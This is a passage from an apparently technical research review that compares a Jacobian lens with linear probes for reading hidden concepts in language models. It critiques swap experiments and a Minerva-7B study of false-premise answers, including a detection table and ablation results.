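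In these experiments, Ostrow and colleagues compared the singular vectors directly with supervised directions. They fitted one set of vectors to predict the activations from the hidden variables (the writing directions of the worked example) and another to predict the hidden variables from the activations (the linear probes). The singular vectors matched both sets in much the same order, though in the persistence experiment the match with the probes was slightly weaker. Singular vectors, which need no labels, can therefore recover what a probe finds when a network has a few independent variables and the output depends on all of them.

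The results were noisier when Ostrow and colleagues varied consistency across contexts. Some singular vectors then matched other quantities, such as whether the current token revealed the hidden variables at all. Researchers can work out what such a direction represents in a toy model, but in a large language model it might remain unlabelled.

### Can an average describe any one prompt?

Ostrow and colleagues also state the most serious objection to the method: "An average Jacobian has no reason to behave like any of its elements." If the model processes each prompt differently, a lens direction may describe an average response that no prompt produces.

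Ostrow and colleagues' theory partly answers this. If the contexts share some response directions, and the context-specific responses mostly cancel, the leading singular vectors of the averaged map stay close to the shared directions. This holds only if what remains after cancellation is small compared with the gaps between the singular values, which they do not show for large language models.

Gurnee and colleagues computed the lens on general text, then used it in swaps that changed answers to individual questions not chosen to resemble that text. When averaged over ten prompts, the lens recovered unspoken steps better than the logit lens and the tuned lens did, so its advantage doesn't depend on a very large sample.

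But the swaps also show that the directions are only approximate. In a test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, and doubling the swap strength raised this to 101. Swaps failed most often when the original concept's lens direction had a low cosine similarity with the activation, and number swaps failed especially often. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or it may represent them along directions that the lens estimates incorrectly.

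Some evidence suggests that better directions than the lens directions exist. In the early middle layers, the SAE features most closely related to J-space had larger effects on the next MLP than the lens directions did. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens only partly captures the directions the model uses. A good probe for one of these concepts could therefore differ from the lens direction because the probe is closer to the direction the model uses.

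### A direct comparison on Minerva-7B

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) compared the lens with a trained probe on the same wrong answers. They used Minerva-7B-Instruct, which was trained mainly on Italian and English text. For each of 25 facts, they wrote five prompts that asserted the same falsehood in different ways. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly. In 18 of those 29, the prompt took the falsehood for granted, as in a question about the population of "London, capital of France".

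For the lens, they checked whether the correct word ranked among the top ten tokens anywhere in layers 19 to 29. For the probe, they trained a logistic regression to classify premises as true or false, using 640 prompts about 64 other facts and pairing each false premise with a true one. They tested the probe at layer 28, within the lens's range, and at layer 10, where it was most accurate in cross-validation (77%).

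| Method | Layers | Detected, of 29 wrong answers | p, compared with the Jacobian lens | False alarms, of 20 true premises |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jacobian lens | 19–29 | 25 | – | – |
| Logit lens | 19–29 | 21 | 0.125 | – |
| Probe, same range | 28 | 14 | 0.013 | 5 |
| Probe, best layer | 10 | 18 | 0.118 | 4 |

The lens detects more than the probe, but the comparison favors the lens. For the lens, Davide and Collovà start with the correct answer and check whether it appears in a list. The probe has to classify a premise as false or not without that answer. The lens can also succeed at any of 11 layers, while each probe reads only one.

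The lens's score depends heavily on the length of the list of top-ranked words. The correct word ranked first for only 5 of the 29 wrong answers, which would put the lens behind both probes. It ranked in the top five for 20, which would put the lens only slightly ahead of the better probe.

A rank also has no false-alarm rate until someone sets a threshold and tests it on suitable controls. For a question about the *Mona Lisa*, the lens listed several competing painters. The right name could appear in such a list because the model represents painters in general, even if it doesn't single out the correct one. Davide and Collovà could test this by counting how often an equally plausible wrong name that isn't in the prompt also reaches the top ten.

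The sample is small too. The 29 errors come from at most 25 facts, so some are about the same fact, but the p-values treat them as independent. At layer 10, the probe detected all four errors that the lens missed. With so few cases, that may be luck, but it suggests the methods could complement each other.

### Removing the falsehood

Davide and Collovà also ablated directions on the 25 prompts where the lens had found the correct word. Removing the lens direction for the false name in layers 19 to 29 corrected 11 answers and made 3 worse, according to two judges who didn't know which direction had been removed. Removing a random direction corrected none. Removing the direction for the correct name changed 12 outputs but corrected none, so general disruption can't explain the result.

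Removing the probe direction in the same layers corrected no answers and changed only three outputs. Davide and Collovà conclude that information a linear probe can decode need not control what the model says. Evidence elsewhere supports that conclusion better, because the two interventions in this test remove different information. The lens direction represents the specific wrong name, such as "London". Removing it at every token position may partly erase the false premise from the prompt, leaving the model with an easier question. The probe direction represents whether a premise is false, and removing that information gives the model no reason to correct the premise. Davide and Collovà also removed the probe direction only in layers 19 to 29, although the probe worked best at layer 10.

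The intervention worked almost as well without the Jacobian. Removing the false name's plain unembedding direction restored the correct word in 12 cases, compared with 13 for the lens direction, according to an automatic check that sometimes counts wrong answers as corrected. The averaged map helped reveal the correct word, but these results don't show that it helped find a better direction to remove.

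A fairer test would train a probe to detect the false name itself, on prompts about London and prompts about other capitals, and ablate that probe's direction in the same layers. The corresponding test for the existing truth probe would push the activation towards "false premise" and check whether the model starts correcting the question.
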